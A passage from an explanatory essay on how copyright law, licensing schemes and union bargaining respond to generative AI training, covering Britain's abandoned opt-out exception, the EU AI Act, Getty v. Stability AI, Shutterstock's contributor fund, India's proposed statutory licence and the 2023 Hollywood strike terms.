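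A badly drafted statute is a greater danger, because judges have less room to limit it. Public Knowledge criticised the COPIED Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2024, which would let creators attach information about a work's origin and then forbid AI systems to use the work without consent. The bill would apply to anyone who used an AI tool, not only to developers. Public Knowledge said a reviewer who quoted a book might break the law by running her review through an AI grammar checker. Documentary makers and parodists could face the same problem.

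Proposals to protect style, or to count competition from similar works as harm, are the main risk to fan artists and fan fiction writers. They borrow characters and imitate styles, usually without permission, and few could pay for a defence. Mantegna cites an average cost of $278,000 to take a US copyright case through appeal. Chhabria's version of market dilution should not apply to them, because it concerns mass production by machine. A general right over style would, because it would cover a person who paints dragons in Greg Rutkowski's style as well as an image generator that imitates him.

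EFF adds that generative AI helps amateurs make things, and compares it to the remixing in hip-hop and collage. Readers of the reprint objected that a musician who samples a record is doing a different kind of creative work. Amateurs could still use licensed generators under a licensing requirement, though they might have fewer to choose from and pay more for them.

### What scraping costs open communities

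AI training also raises costs for volunteer projects that publish freely. The Wikimedia Foundation, which pays for its servers with donations, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used to serve images and other media had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots made about 35% of its page views but accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request rarely read pages that the foundation has to fetch from its central servers.

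AI can also draw away the visitors that online communities depend on. Fagan (2026) argues that AI summaries sharply reduce visits to the sites they draw on, leading to paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, the economist Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. A licence fee would not bring back people who now ask a chatbot. The decline also reduces the supply of open text, since Stack Overflow's parent network is one of the Common Pile's sources.

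Many websites have responded by blocking crawlers. Shayne Longpre, who also worked on the Common Pile, led *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, sites had used robots.txt to close more than 5% of C4's text to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text.

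These blocks let website owners refuse copying without a change in copyright law, but their effect varies. Stein's ruling on robots.txt gave them little legal force in the United States, while in the European Union a machine-readable refusal can remove the legal permission to copy. They also most restrict the developers who obey them. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gathers web pages for anyone to use, skips sites that opt out, so researchers who rely on it lose the text from those sites. OpenAI can instead sign a contract with a site, as it did with Reddit.

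In June 2025 Creative Commons, which wrote the licences used by Wikipedia and much of the Common Pile, proposed "CC signals" as a middle option between blocking AI developers and letting them use work without conditions. The signals let the holder of a collection tell developers what it wants in return for use. With every signal, the holder asks for credit. With some, it also asks for money or other support, either for itself or for the wider community, and with one it asks that the resulting AI system be open. Creative Commons expected the signals to be legally binding in some cases and only a moral request in others. A developer that already ignores robots.txt has little reason to honour a moral request, and giving credit may be as hard for a small open project as it is for Copilot.

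## Britain's dispute over an exception for AI training

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train AI on any work unless its owner refused. Refusals would be legally binding, unlike Creative Commons' signals, which developers follow voluntarily. Most creative workers saw the proposal as a loss because British law already required a licence for commercial training. The government dropped the plan in March 2026 after more than a year of protest. But few developers train large models in Britain, so it is unclear how much the licence requirement is worth to creators.

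### From consultation to compromise

Britain has no general fair use defence. It has a text and data mining exception, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 a previous government announced an exception for any purpose, then gave it up the next year when the creative industries objected. The consultation that opened on 17 December 2024 offered four options, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

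1. Leave the law as it was.
2. Require licences for training in all cases.
3. Allow data mining for any purpose.
4. Allow it unless the owner opts out, and make developers more open about their training data.

Ministers preferred the fourth option. When the consultation closed on 25 February 2025, newspapers across the country printed the same cover with the slogan "Make It Fair", and more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album recorded in empty studios. The newspapers had a financial interest of their own, because under British law an employer normally owns what its staff journalists write, so licence fees for a newspaper's archive would go to the publisher first.

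The government received 11,520 responses. Only 3% backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Many respondents used template letters from campaign groups, so the figure is a poor guide to wider public opinion. Some AI companies and researchers also objected, telling the government that an opt-out would leave Britain with stricter rules than its rivals and so would not attract developers.

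Parliament was already debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mostly concerned other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, used the bill to fight the plan. In January 2025 the Lords adopted her amendments, which would have made developers with links to Britain follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models, and disclose their sources. The government had the House of Commons remove them. Kidron returned with narrower amendments that would have required ministers to make developers tell copyright owners which works they had used. The Lords passed one by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May, and the Commons rejected it two days later.

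The bill went back and forth between the Lords and the Commons until June. The Lords can delay a bill, but by convention they eventually give way to the elected Commons. In return, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, both by 18 March 2026 (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright*, 2026). The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not require developers to disclose anything.

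The government published both documents on the last permitted day. It no longer preferred the opt-out, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it had no preferred option. It admitted that its evidence on how copyright affects AI in Britain was "limited and uncertain", and its economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) notes that commercial training in Britain still requires a licence. Creators had stopped the exception but gained no new way to enforce existing law.

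Progress since then has been slow. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty to disclose training data and drew more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice. In October, after the government had reorganised its departments, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital policy, asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would publish its promised review of how creators can control their work online.

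### What silence means

Under an opt-in rule, a developer has to find the owner of a work, ask permission, and treat silence as a refusal. An opt-out rule treats silence as permission, so an owner who objects has to know that crawlers exist, choose a signal they will recognise, and attach it wherever the work appears.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographers, 100 want to refuse AI training on their pictures, 100 would happily let anyone do it, and 800 never think about it. A developer may use the work of 100 photographers under opt-in, and of 900 under opt-out if the 100 who object manage to signal it. The rules differ only in how they treat the other 800, who own most of the pictures.

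Copyright owners can signal an objection to AI training in several ways, but each has gaps. A robots.txt file covers a website, and only the person who runs the site can edit it, so an illustrator who sells a drawing to a magazine depends on the magazine's settings. Information stored in an image file stays with the file when it is copied, but many platforms remove it on upload, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A central register could cover a work wherever it appears, but developers would need software that recognises cropped pictures and re-recorded songs. The UK government concedes that current tools don't meet every owner's needs and that not all developers comply with them.

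Copies on other people's websites are the hardest problem for an opt-out. Suppose a songwriter blocks crawlers on her own site, but fifty lyrics sites publish the same words without a block. If her opt-out covers only her own site, a developer can lawfully take the lyrics from any of the fifty. If it covers the song itself, the developer has to recognise the song wherever it appears. Opt-in avoids this problem in principle, because the developer needs her permission whichever copy it uses.

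Timing also favours developers under an opt-out. Opting out in 2026 covers later copying, but it doesn't remove a song from a model finished in 2025. Artists who learn about a new crawler from the news will usually be too late to stop its first visit.

### Finding out what a developer copied

Owners can't enforce either rule unless they can find out whether a developer used their work. The Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. It complains, among other things, that Google trained the underlying models on its articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) found nothing to support that assumption. Partly for that reason, Szpunar advised the judges to declare the questions about training inadmissible (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante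 el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). An outsider has no reliable way to tell whether Google used the articles.

The picture agency Getty Images had better evidence against Stability AI than a novelist would usually have against a developer, because Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a distorted Getty watermark, and prose carries no such mark. Even so, according to BusinessCloud, Getty says it spent millions of pounds pursuing this one developer. It said that even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their work because of the lack of transparency rules.

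Kidron's transparency amendments were more useful to creators than a simple vote against the exception would have been. If developers had to disclose their sources, a copyright owner could see whether they had honoured an opt-out or copied without a licence. Disclosure would therefore help under three of the government's four options. It would help less under the fourth, a broad exception with no right to refuse, though owners could still use it to look for pirated sources.

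Technology companies told the government that any transparency commitments should be high-level and led by industry. They have a point about the burden, since a developer that copies billions of pages can't name the owner of each. But it can keep a record of the web addresses it visited, and an owner could search that record without seeing the rest. Disclosure would also remove a legal disadvantage for open projects such as the Common Pile, which already publish their sources.

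### The case for an exception

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, supported the opt-out plan in 2025 but wanted better tools than robots.txt to make it work. It compared training to ordinary learning, arguing that a consultant who reads the news and sells advice based on it owes the newspaper only the price of access, and that Tracey Emin owed Louise Bourgeois no fee for inspiring her. The argument resembles Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, and Judge Chhabria's objection about scale applies to both.

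The institute also expected little lasting profit from models trained on public data, because competition would push prices down. This looks wrong so far, since Anthropic took in more than it spent in the first half of 2026. But some of that money may have come from applications, where the institute did expect profits.

Its main economic argument was that strict rules would drive developers to countries with looser ones. The UK government's comparison shows how much the exceptions vary:

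| Place | What the exception covers | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Non-commercial research | No |
| European Union | Research, and mining for any other purpose | Not for research; otherwise yes, in machine-readable form for online works |
| Japan | Uses that aren't meant to let anyone enjoy the work's expression, unless they unreasonably harm owners | Official guidance suggests that technical blocks such as robots.txt can work |
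| Singapore | Commercial and non-commercial analysis, even of pirated copies if the user didn't know | No |

Japan's exception is narrower than its reputation suggests, and Singapore's is the broadest of the four. A British opt-out would have been stricter than Singapore's rule, and also stricter than US law if American judges accept fair use, so a developer choosing a country only for its copyright law would still have gone elsewhere. Chips, electricity and staff also matter, and the government concluded it was uncertain whether any reform would bring much AI investment to Britain.

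The exception would probably have helped small British companies more than large foreign ones. Many small British companies adapt an existing American or Chinese model to a particular job by training it further on specialised data. If a start-up in Manchester copies 10,000 medical articles for this purpose, it needs licences for those under copyright. An American company can copy the same articles in Texas, rely on fair use, and sell the finished model in Manchester. British law places a heavier burden on the small local firm, which helps entrench the large foreign one. Neither side of the campaign said much about this effect.

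The economist Bertin Martens, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, makes a different objection, that opt-outs are inefficient. When an owner withholds an article, the model gets worse and nobody else gains a copy. Owners and developers also spend time sending and checking opt-out signals. The argument is convincing for a novel from 1995, which already exists regardless of the law on training. It is weaker for news, because reporters have to produce new articles every day and publishers need income to pay them. Whether licence fees would keep more reporters employed depends on the size of the fees, and a few pounds per article would make little difference.

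### What creators stood to lose

Creators made two main arguments against the exception. The first was that an opt-out would be impractical, and they were largely right because of the problem of reposted copies. The second was that developers would learn from their work without paying and then compete with them. That is true, but keeping the licensing requirement does not by itself prevent it, because developers can train abroad.

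Creative workers' campaign against the exception therefore protected their legal rights more than their income. Those rights, which they would have lost under an exception, could still become valuable if Britain restricted models trained elsewhere or if more developers wanted to train models in Britain. Nothing in the government's report suggests that British illustrators or songwriters have earned more because Britain rejected the opt-out. Ministers have also declined to intervene in the licensing market, where some respondents worried that large rightsholders would do better than individuals.

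British law is even less useful to people who want to slow AI. Britain accounts for about 3% of the world economy, so a developer that cannot train there loses little. The defeat of the opt-out plan will not have delayed any model that a company was going to build in the United States.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty's lawsuit shows that a national licensing requirement can do little about training abroad. Getty sued Stability AI in London, where the company is based, in January 2023. But it couldn't prove that any of the relevant copying had happened in Britain, and it dropped its claim about training at the end of the trial. As the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out, the High Court never decided whether training without a licence infringes copyright.

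Getty kept a second claim, about imports. British law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Stability had let people in Britain download Stable Diffusion's weights, and Getty argued that the model was such an article, like a pirated DVD pressed overseas.

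In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a downloaded model, could be an article, but she ruled that this model was not an infringing copy because its weights had never contained Getty's pictures. According to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, she held that using infringing copies to make something doesn't make the result one.

The Munich court reached the opposite result on Suno's model, but it had evidence that the model had memorised six songs, so the two rulings may conflict less than they appear to. An early version of Stable Diffusion returned a near-identical copy of a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, so its weights evidently held enough information to reproduce some pictures. A copyright owner who could extract her own photograph from a model would have a stronger case in London than Getty had.

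Getty took the import claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The judges can't settle whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

A ruling for Getty on imports could also apply to developers who share their models but not to the large companies that sell access to theirs. Downloading an open model such as Stable Diffusion brings a copy of its weights into the country, whereas ChatGPT's weights stay on OpenAI's servers and users in Britain receive only its answers. Parliament could extend the rule to services as well as downloads, but the Tony Blair Institute warned that applying British copyright rules to foreign models might leave people in Britain without the newest tools.

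### The EU's rule for models trained elsewhere

The European Union has had an opt-out since 2019. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the preamble, the policy is required wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage by training under looser rules.

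Suppose an American developer in Texas copies a French novelist's website despite its valid opt-out. The copying probably doesn't infringe French copyright, because it happened abroad. But if the developer then offers the model in Paris, the European Commission can examine its copyright policy and, under the Act as adopted, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can make this threat more credibly than Britain can, because few developers want to lose a market of about 450 million people.

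The novelist gets no share of such a fine. The Act gives her no right to damages, and the Commission decides whether to enforce it. The rule on foreign training is also open to challenge because it appears in the Act's preamble, which can help judges interpret the law but cannot create a duty that the articles don't contain. Szpunar discussed training outside the EU only in a part of his opinion that he called hypothetical, and he reserved the right to change his provisional views.

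The training summaries are less detailed than Kidron wanted. In its template, the Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken. A heavily scraped national newspaper will probably appear on that list, but a photographer's small website probably won't. She may also learn nothing about copies of her pictures on larger sites.

European publishers may have more success challenging what chatbots do after training. Gemini can fetch a news article and use it to answer a question, and Szpunar thought this could infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. He also thought EU law could govern this use without breaching the principle that copyright is territorial. A developer can't avoid such a claim by training in Texas, because the claim concerns answers given to people in Europe. The right belongs to press publishers, and EU law entitles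 journalists and other authors to an appropriate share of the revenue, but novelists and illustrators whose work appears only in books get nothing from it.

Some legal scholars fear that judges will push Europe too far towards licences. Their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in Like Company's case could leave Europeans buying AI as a service from foreign multinationals, without settling whether creators had consented or how to divide the money. An opt-out reduces that danger because developers need no licence for most works. However, owners can charge for their work only if they first opt out and a developer then wants it enough to pay.

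## Shutterstock's contributor fund and proposals to pay creators without a veto

A photographer who never opts out under the EU's rule earns nothing when a developer trains on her pictures. If she sells through the stock picture agency Shutterstock, she earns something, because Shutterstock licenses its contributors' pictures to AI developers by default and gives the contributors a share of the money. Some scholars and an Indian government committee want the law to create a similar arrangement for all creative workers. Developers could train on any work without asking, but they would have to pay. Creative workers would lose the power to refuse, and whether the income makes up for that would depend on how much reaches them and how the payments affect demand for their work.

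### What Shutterstock pays photographers

In July 2021, Shutterstock began selling large datasets of pictures with captions and keywords. Developers use them to train software that recognises or generates images. Shutterstock says its Contributor Fund gives contributors 20% of the revenue on average, divided according to how much of their content the datasets contain. If a developer paid $1 million for ten million pictures, the photographers would share $200,000, or 2 cents a picture. Earnings from AI images that customers generate on Shutterstock's own site go into the same fund.

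Shutterstock did not ask photographers before selling their pictures in datasets. It relied on a clause in its existing terms that let it develop new products, and added an opt-out only in January 2023. The opt-out applies to future datasets, not pictures already sold. Shutterstock says only about 1% of contributors have used it. The rest may be content, may not have noticed the setting, or may see no point in withholding a few hundred pictures out of hundreds of millions.

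Shutterstock says the fund has paid hundreds of thousands of artists. The best evidence of the amounts is a small survey by Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports that he asked 58 colleagues what they had received in May 2023. The median payment was $0.0069 per picture, and the fund pays twice a year. At that rate, a photographer with the median portfolio of 2,112 pictures would have received about $15.

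Kneschke multiplied the median by Shutterstock's 615 million images and estimated a total payout of $4.24 million. He should have used the average, $0.0078, which gives $4.8 million. Neither figure is reliable, because the 58 photographers were not a random sample and Shutterstock did not respond when PetaPixel asked it to confirm the numbers. Even if the actual payments were five times what the survey found, the typical photographer would have earned about $73 for half a year.

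Adobe, which runs a competing picture library, pays a yearly bonus to contributors whose work trained its Firefly image generator. Adobe says its terms already allowed the training, and it gives no details about future bonuses, so contributors can't count on the next one.

Since June 2023 Shutterstock has also accepted some pictures for AI training alone, including pictures that it would reject for its ordinary marketplace. Photographers can earn money from these pictures even though no ordinary customer will buy them. A recent economic model suggests that paying for training data could push more photographers to earn money this way.

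### Two creators and a platform that sells AI pictures

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, took Shutterstock's fund as the inspiration for their payment rule. Their paper is pure theory and contains no sales data. It describes a platform with two creators, H and L, of whom H makes the better pictures. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with L's style at 0 and H's at 1. The platform sets one price, *P*, for both creators' pictures and another, *P*(AI), for pictures that its own AI generates. A buyer at position *x* compares three values:

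- L's picture: *U*(L) = *q*(L) − *P* − *x*
- H's picture: *U*(H) = *q*(H) − *P* − (1 − *x*)
- An AI picture: *U*(AI) = *q*(AI) − *P*(AI) − *κ*

Here *q* is quality and *κ* is the effort of writing prompts. The buyer takes the option with the highest value, or buys nothing if all three values are below zero.

The AI's quality, *q*(AI), depends on its training data. If both creators contribute, it is the average of their qualities plus *q*(base), the quality the AI would have without them. Prompting then takes no effort, and every buyer gets a picture that fits her taste exactly. If L leaves, the AI loses the quality that came from her, and prompting becomes harder for buyers whose tastes are far from H's style.

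Creators receive a share, *α*, of the revenue from their own sales. Writing *D* for the number of sales, creator *j* earns

*V*(*j*) = *α* × *D*(*j*) × *P*

when the platform pays nothing for training. When it does pay, and both creators contribute, each also gets half of the creators' share of AI revenue:

*V*(*j*) = *α* × [*D*(*j*) × *P* + ½ × *D*(AI) × *P*(AI)]

Each creator has a fixed cost of staying on the platform, which is higher for H. A creator who can't cover this cost leaves and takes her training data with her. To sell on the platform, she must let it train on her work, unless it pays for training, in which case she can refuse and keep selling.

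### A worked example

In their example, Luo and colleagues set quality at 0.7 for H and 0.4 for L, set the creators' share at 30%, and assume the AI is worth nothing without the creators' data. The table applies their formulas to these values, counting one unit of value as $100 and assuming 1,000 buyers. Incomes are shown before subtracting the creators' costs, which are $516 for L and $902 for H.

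| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55.00 | $55.00 |
| L's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| H's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| L's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| H's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
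| Buyers' gain beyond the price | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

If the platform doesn't pay creators for training, it would like more buyers to switch to AI, because it keeps the whole $55 from an AI picture and only $24.57 from a creator's. It could make them switch by charging more for creators' pictures, but L only just covers her cost at the current price of $35.10 and would leave if it rose. Without her pictures to train on, the AI would be no better than H's own pictures for any buyer, and the platform's profit would fall to $8,575 at most. The platform therefore holds the price down to keep L.

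With payment, L's share of AI revenue more than covers her cost. The platform no longer needs anyone to buy her pictures, so it raises the price to $62.50. Even the buyer whose taste fits L perfectly values her picture at only $40, so L sells nothing. She stays as a supplier of training data, because if she refused to contribute, she would lose the AI money without regaining any customers.

L loses her customers because the platform raises the price of her work. The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases.

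Both creators earn more, and buyers lose nearly everything they had gained. Those who switch to AI pay exactly what the picture is worth to them, and the few who still buy from H pay much more than before. Total surplus, the combined gain of buyers, creators and platform after costs, rises by about 5% because more buyers get a picture that matches their taste. The platform loses about $4,000, so it would pay creators only if the law required it. If the creators' costs were about two-thirds higher, the platform would choose to pay them because keeping L through sales alone would be too expensive.

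The difference grows as AI improves. Without payment, the platform charges more for AI pictures and leaves the creators' sales unchanged. With payment, H loses her customers too, which in the example happens once the AI would be worth $15 without the creators' data. Each creator would then earn $10,500 from training data and nothing from sales.

Luo and colleagues also tried different assumptions. If prompting costs a buyer the equivalent of more than about $36 in the example, L gets some customers back. If the platform divides the AI money by quality instead of equally, about $2,081 moves from L to H, but sales and prices stay the same.

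### Would this happen outside a closed platform?

The result holds only if a platform sells both kinds of picture and sets both prices. OpenAI has trained on novels but doesn't control their prices, so if a law made it pay novelists, it couldn't respond by making their books more expensive. AI-written books would still compete with theirs, but the payment would not make that competition worse in the way the model describes. Stock picture agencies fit the model best. A record label earning money from a licensed music generator has a somewhat similar reason to care less about its artists' sales.

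Creators must also be able to harm the AI by withdrawing their work. Luo and colleagues say this is most realistic where training licences expire or the platform needs a steady supply of new work. They add that a platform with permanent rights has less reason to protect sales. An author whose book was in a collection a developer downloaded in 2021 can't remove it from the finished model.

The third problem is the number of creators, and it makes me doubt the result even for Shutterstock.

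A platform with only two creators loses most of its profit if one leaves. A photographer with 2,112 of Shutterstock's 615 million images supplies about one picture in 290,000, so the platform would lose almost nothing if she left. A platform that size has no need to protect her sales, whether or not it pays for training. Without payment, she could lose both her customers and her income, unless many photographers left together. Paying creators on a large platform may therefore cause little extra displacement, but the payments may also be too small to keep anyone in business.

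### India's mandatory licence

In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee on AI and copyright. Film, music and news companies told it that they wanted voluntary licences. Most technology companies wanted a free exception for training. The committee gave neither side what it asked for. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) proposes a statutory licence, which would work as follows:

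1. Developers may train on any copyrighted work to which they have lawful access, and owners cannot refuse.
2. Developers pay a percentage of the revenue from the resulting AI systems, at a rate that a government-appointed committee sets and courts can review.
3. A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, collects the money.
4. Its member organisations, one for each class of work, pay the owners. Owners who belong to no organisation can also claim if they register their works.

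According to Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime*, the royalty would be a percentage of worldwide earnings from commercial systems, and developers would have to file summaries of their training data.

The committee rejected an opt-out because many small creators would not know about it. It rejected voluntary licences because developers would have to negotiate with perhaps a billion owners, and because models trained without the works of those who refused might be more biased. The technology industry association Nasscom dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

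A start-up would pay far less than a large company because the charge depends on revenue, and the start-up would also avoid the cost of separate contracts. The U.S. Copyright Office also thinks that payments based on revenue may suit smaller developers, though it prefers voluntary collective licensing to a compulsory scheme.

The plan's promise to small creators is weaker. Creators who have never heard of an opt-out are unlikely to register their works for a royalty. India also has only four registered copyright societies, which cover sound recordings, films, songs and scripts, so novelists and photographers would depend on other organisations or new ones.

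India has not adopted the plan, and a court ruling has since made it less urgent for developers. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes this as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Bansal provisionally found that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, a defence in Indian law that permits copying for certain purposes. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, quotes the judge's view that language models would be "economically unviable" if developers needed licences from multiple sources. DPIIT's plan avoids that problem, since a developer would need only one licence. But if training is already lawful and free, the royalty is a new cost that developers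 have little reason to support.

The committee had promised a second paper, on who owns AI output and who is liable for it, by February 2026. The committee still had not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Two dollars a work

Suppose AI companies earned $10 billion a year in a country and paid 2% of it, or $200 million, to creators. If that were divided equally among 100 million works, each work would receive $2. A novelist with ten books would receive $20 a year, or $10 if her publishers took half.

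Paying by length wouldn't help novelists much. If $200 million were divided equally over as many words as Llama 3's training text contains, a novelist would get $1.82 for a 100,000-word novel.

Paying the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,127 a book for 100 million works would cost $313 billion. AI revenue may grow far beyond $10 billion, but at $1 trillion a 2% royalty would still bring only $200 a work.

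The small payments that make a statutory licence for training disappointing for authors might also help make it lawful. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets countries make exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if the exceptions neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its owner. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* explains that a statutory licence might not conflict with normal exploitation, because each work earns so little from training. A licence as broad as India's would have more difficulty qualifying as a special case, since it would cover almost every kind of work. A narrower licence might qualify, but it wouldn't protect developers whose models repeat memorised passages.

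### Who should get how much?

Equal shares are simple but crude, because a prize-winning novel would earn as much as a product description. Shutterstock instead pays by volume. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that this can encourage people to upload masses of AI-generated pictures to claim a larger share of a fund meant to compensate human creators, unless the platform can detect such pictures.

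Paying for each work's influence on the AI would be fairer, but that influence is very hard to measure. One method, Data Shapley, estimates how much a supplier's data improves a model when added to different combinations of other suppliers' data. An exact calculation compares eight combinations for three suppliers, including the empty one, and more than a million for 20. Each combination may require retraining the model. Chaimanowong considers the method practical only for dividing money among a few large suppliers.

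In 2024, Pamela Samuelson pointed to a further difficulty with collective licensing, whose feasibility she also examined in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As DPIIT summarises her 2024 argument, past schemes each dealt with one industry, whereas AI systems learn from text, pictures, music and video together. A separate licence for each would be impractical, and a universal one would have to set relative values for very different kinds of work. A committee deciding how much a song is worth relative to a photograph would have no market price to guide it.

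Voluntary collective licences avoid some of these disputes and preserve a veto, because owners join only if they like the terms. The Swedish songwriters' society STIM launched one for AI in September 2025, and licensing bodies in the United States and Britain have announced others. But Wolters Kluwer notes that these licences cover only owners who know about them and choose to join, and that small independent creators often do neither. Under extended collective licensing, the society's deal also covers non-members unless they opt out. This includes owners whom voluntary licences miss, but it brings back the problems of opting out.

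### A levy on finished AI products

The law professor Martin Senftleben would charge for AI products once they are on the market, but not for training. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) aims to remove copyright obstacles to training while ensuring that authors get paid. He has warned that charging developers before they have anything to sell imposes the cost at the wrong stage and could hold back innovation.

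Europe has long used levies for copying that nobody can police. Many countries add a small charge to the price of blank discs, phones or other devices that people use to copy music at home, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds. *A literature review of "lawful" text and data mining* describes Tylec and colleagues' proposal for a similar system for AI.

A levy on sales, unlike the British licensing requirement, would also apply to developers that train abroad. But each country should charge only for sales to its own residents, because if ten countries each took 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, as India's plan might encourage them to do, the company would owe 20% of that revenue. A university that gave its model away would owe nothing under a levy on sales.

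A levy or a statutory licence would do little to slow AI, because either would remove creators' veto and the threat of an order to delete a model.

The levy could help creative workers more if governments stopped trying to pay for every work. The same $200 million would give 20,000 working writers, artists and musicians $10,000 each, enough to affect whether some of them could continue. But the money would then be an arts grant rather than a payment for the use of anyone's work. Somebody would have to choose the recipients, and many people whose work had trained the models would get nothing.

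## The Hollywood strikes: bargaining as an alternative to copyright

A levy or a statutory licence would pay people for the use of works they own, but most Hollywood screenwriters own no copyright in the scripts they are hired to write, which are works made for hire. The writers still won limits on AI in 2023 by going on strike. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was on strike for 148 days, from May to September, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118 days, from July to November. AI was one of several issues, along with pay from streaming. John Rogers, who co-chairs the guild's AI committee, told its magazine, Written By, that the studios had at first refused to discuss AI protections.

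Both unions use sectoral bargaining, in which workers across an industry negotiate one contract with all its main employers. An association of producers negotiates for the studios. Netflix and Disney therefore owe writers the same minimum terms, and neither can undercut the other by getting cheaper terms for replacing writers with software.

### The writers' terms

The guild's guide for members, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out what the 2023 contract requires:

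- **Credit.** AI is not a writer, and text that it generates can't count as the source material on which a film's writing credits partly depend.
- **Pay.** A company that gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script must pay her as the script's first writer.
- **Choice.** A company can't make a writer use AI. She may use it if the company agrees.
- **Disclosure.** A company must tell a writer if material it gives her contains AI-generated text.

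Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the pay clause, it could generate a bad draft for a few dollars, hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate and save almost $60,000. With the clause, it must pay the writer the full $100,000. The clause also protects the writer however the developer trained the AI system, whereas copyright would help her only if somebody had copied work she owned.

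These clauses protect only writers whom a studio hires. If AI let one writer do the work of five, the studio could hire one and pay her in full. Staffing rules are part of the guild's response. The 2023 contract set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, and under the 2026 contract, more programmes must employ two writers during production, in addition to the one who runs the show. A staffing rule protects jobs more directly than copyright law does, but only on shows that studios decide to make. The WGA (2026) says in its summary of the new contract that there are fewer writing jobs because the industry has contracted.

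In 2025 the guild reported that it had met with every major studio and seen no evidence that any of them was generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI-generated scripts. The contract may have deterred the studios, but the software may also have been too poor to be useful to them. The guild also relies heavily on what studios and members tell it, so it could have missed some cases.

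### The actors' terms

A studio can imitate an actor's face or voice without infringing any copyright the actor owns, so SAG-AFTRA bargained mainly over consent. The new terms, set out in the union's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), distinguish digital replicas, which imitate an identifiable performer, from synthetic performers, generated figures that look human but resemble no particular person. The table compares the 2023 terms with the 2026 changes listed in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

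| Use | 2023 terms | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of an actor in a film that employs her | Consent to a reasonably specific use; pay for the days she would have worked | Replicas built from ordinary footage count too; dubbing into other languages with a replica will need consent from July 2027 |
| The same replica in another film | New consent and separate bargaining, with a minimum of the daily rate | The studio stays responsible if it transfers the replica, unless the union approves the new owner |
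| Replica of an actor the film does not employ | Consent and bargaining, with no minimum | At least the daily rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a human would earn them |
| Replica of a background actor | Consent; studios can't use replicas to avoid hiring the background actors the contract covers | Studios need a business reason they can state before asking to scan anyone |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining over payment, "if any" | Studios don't intend such use unless it adds "significant additional value" |

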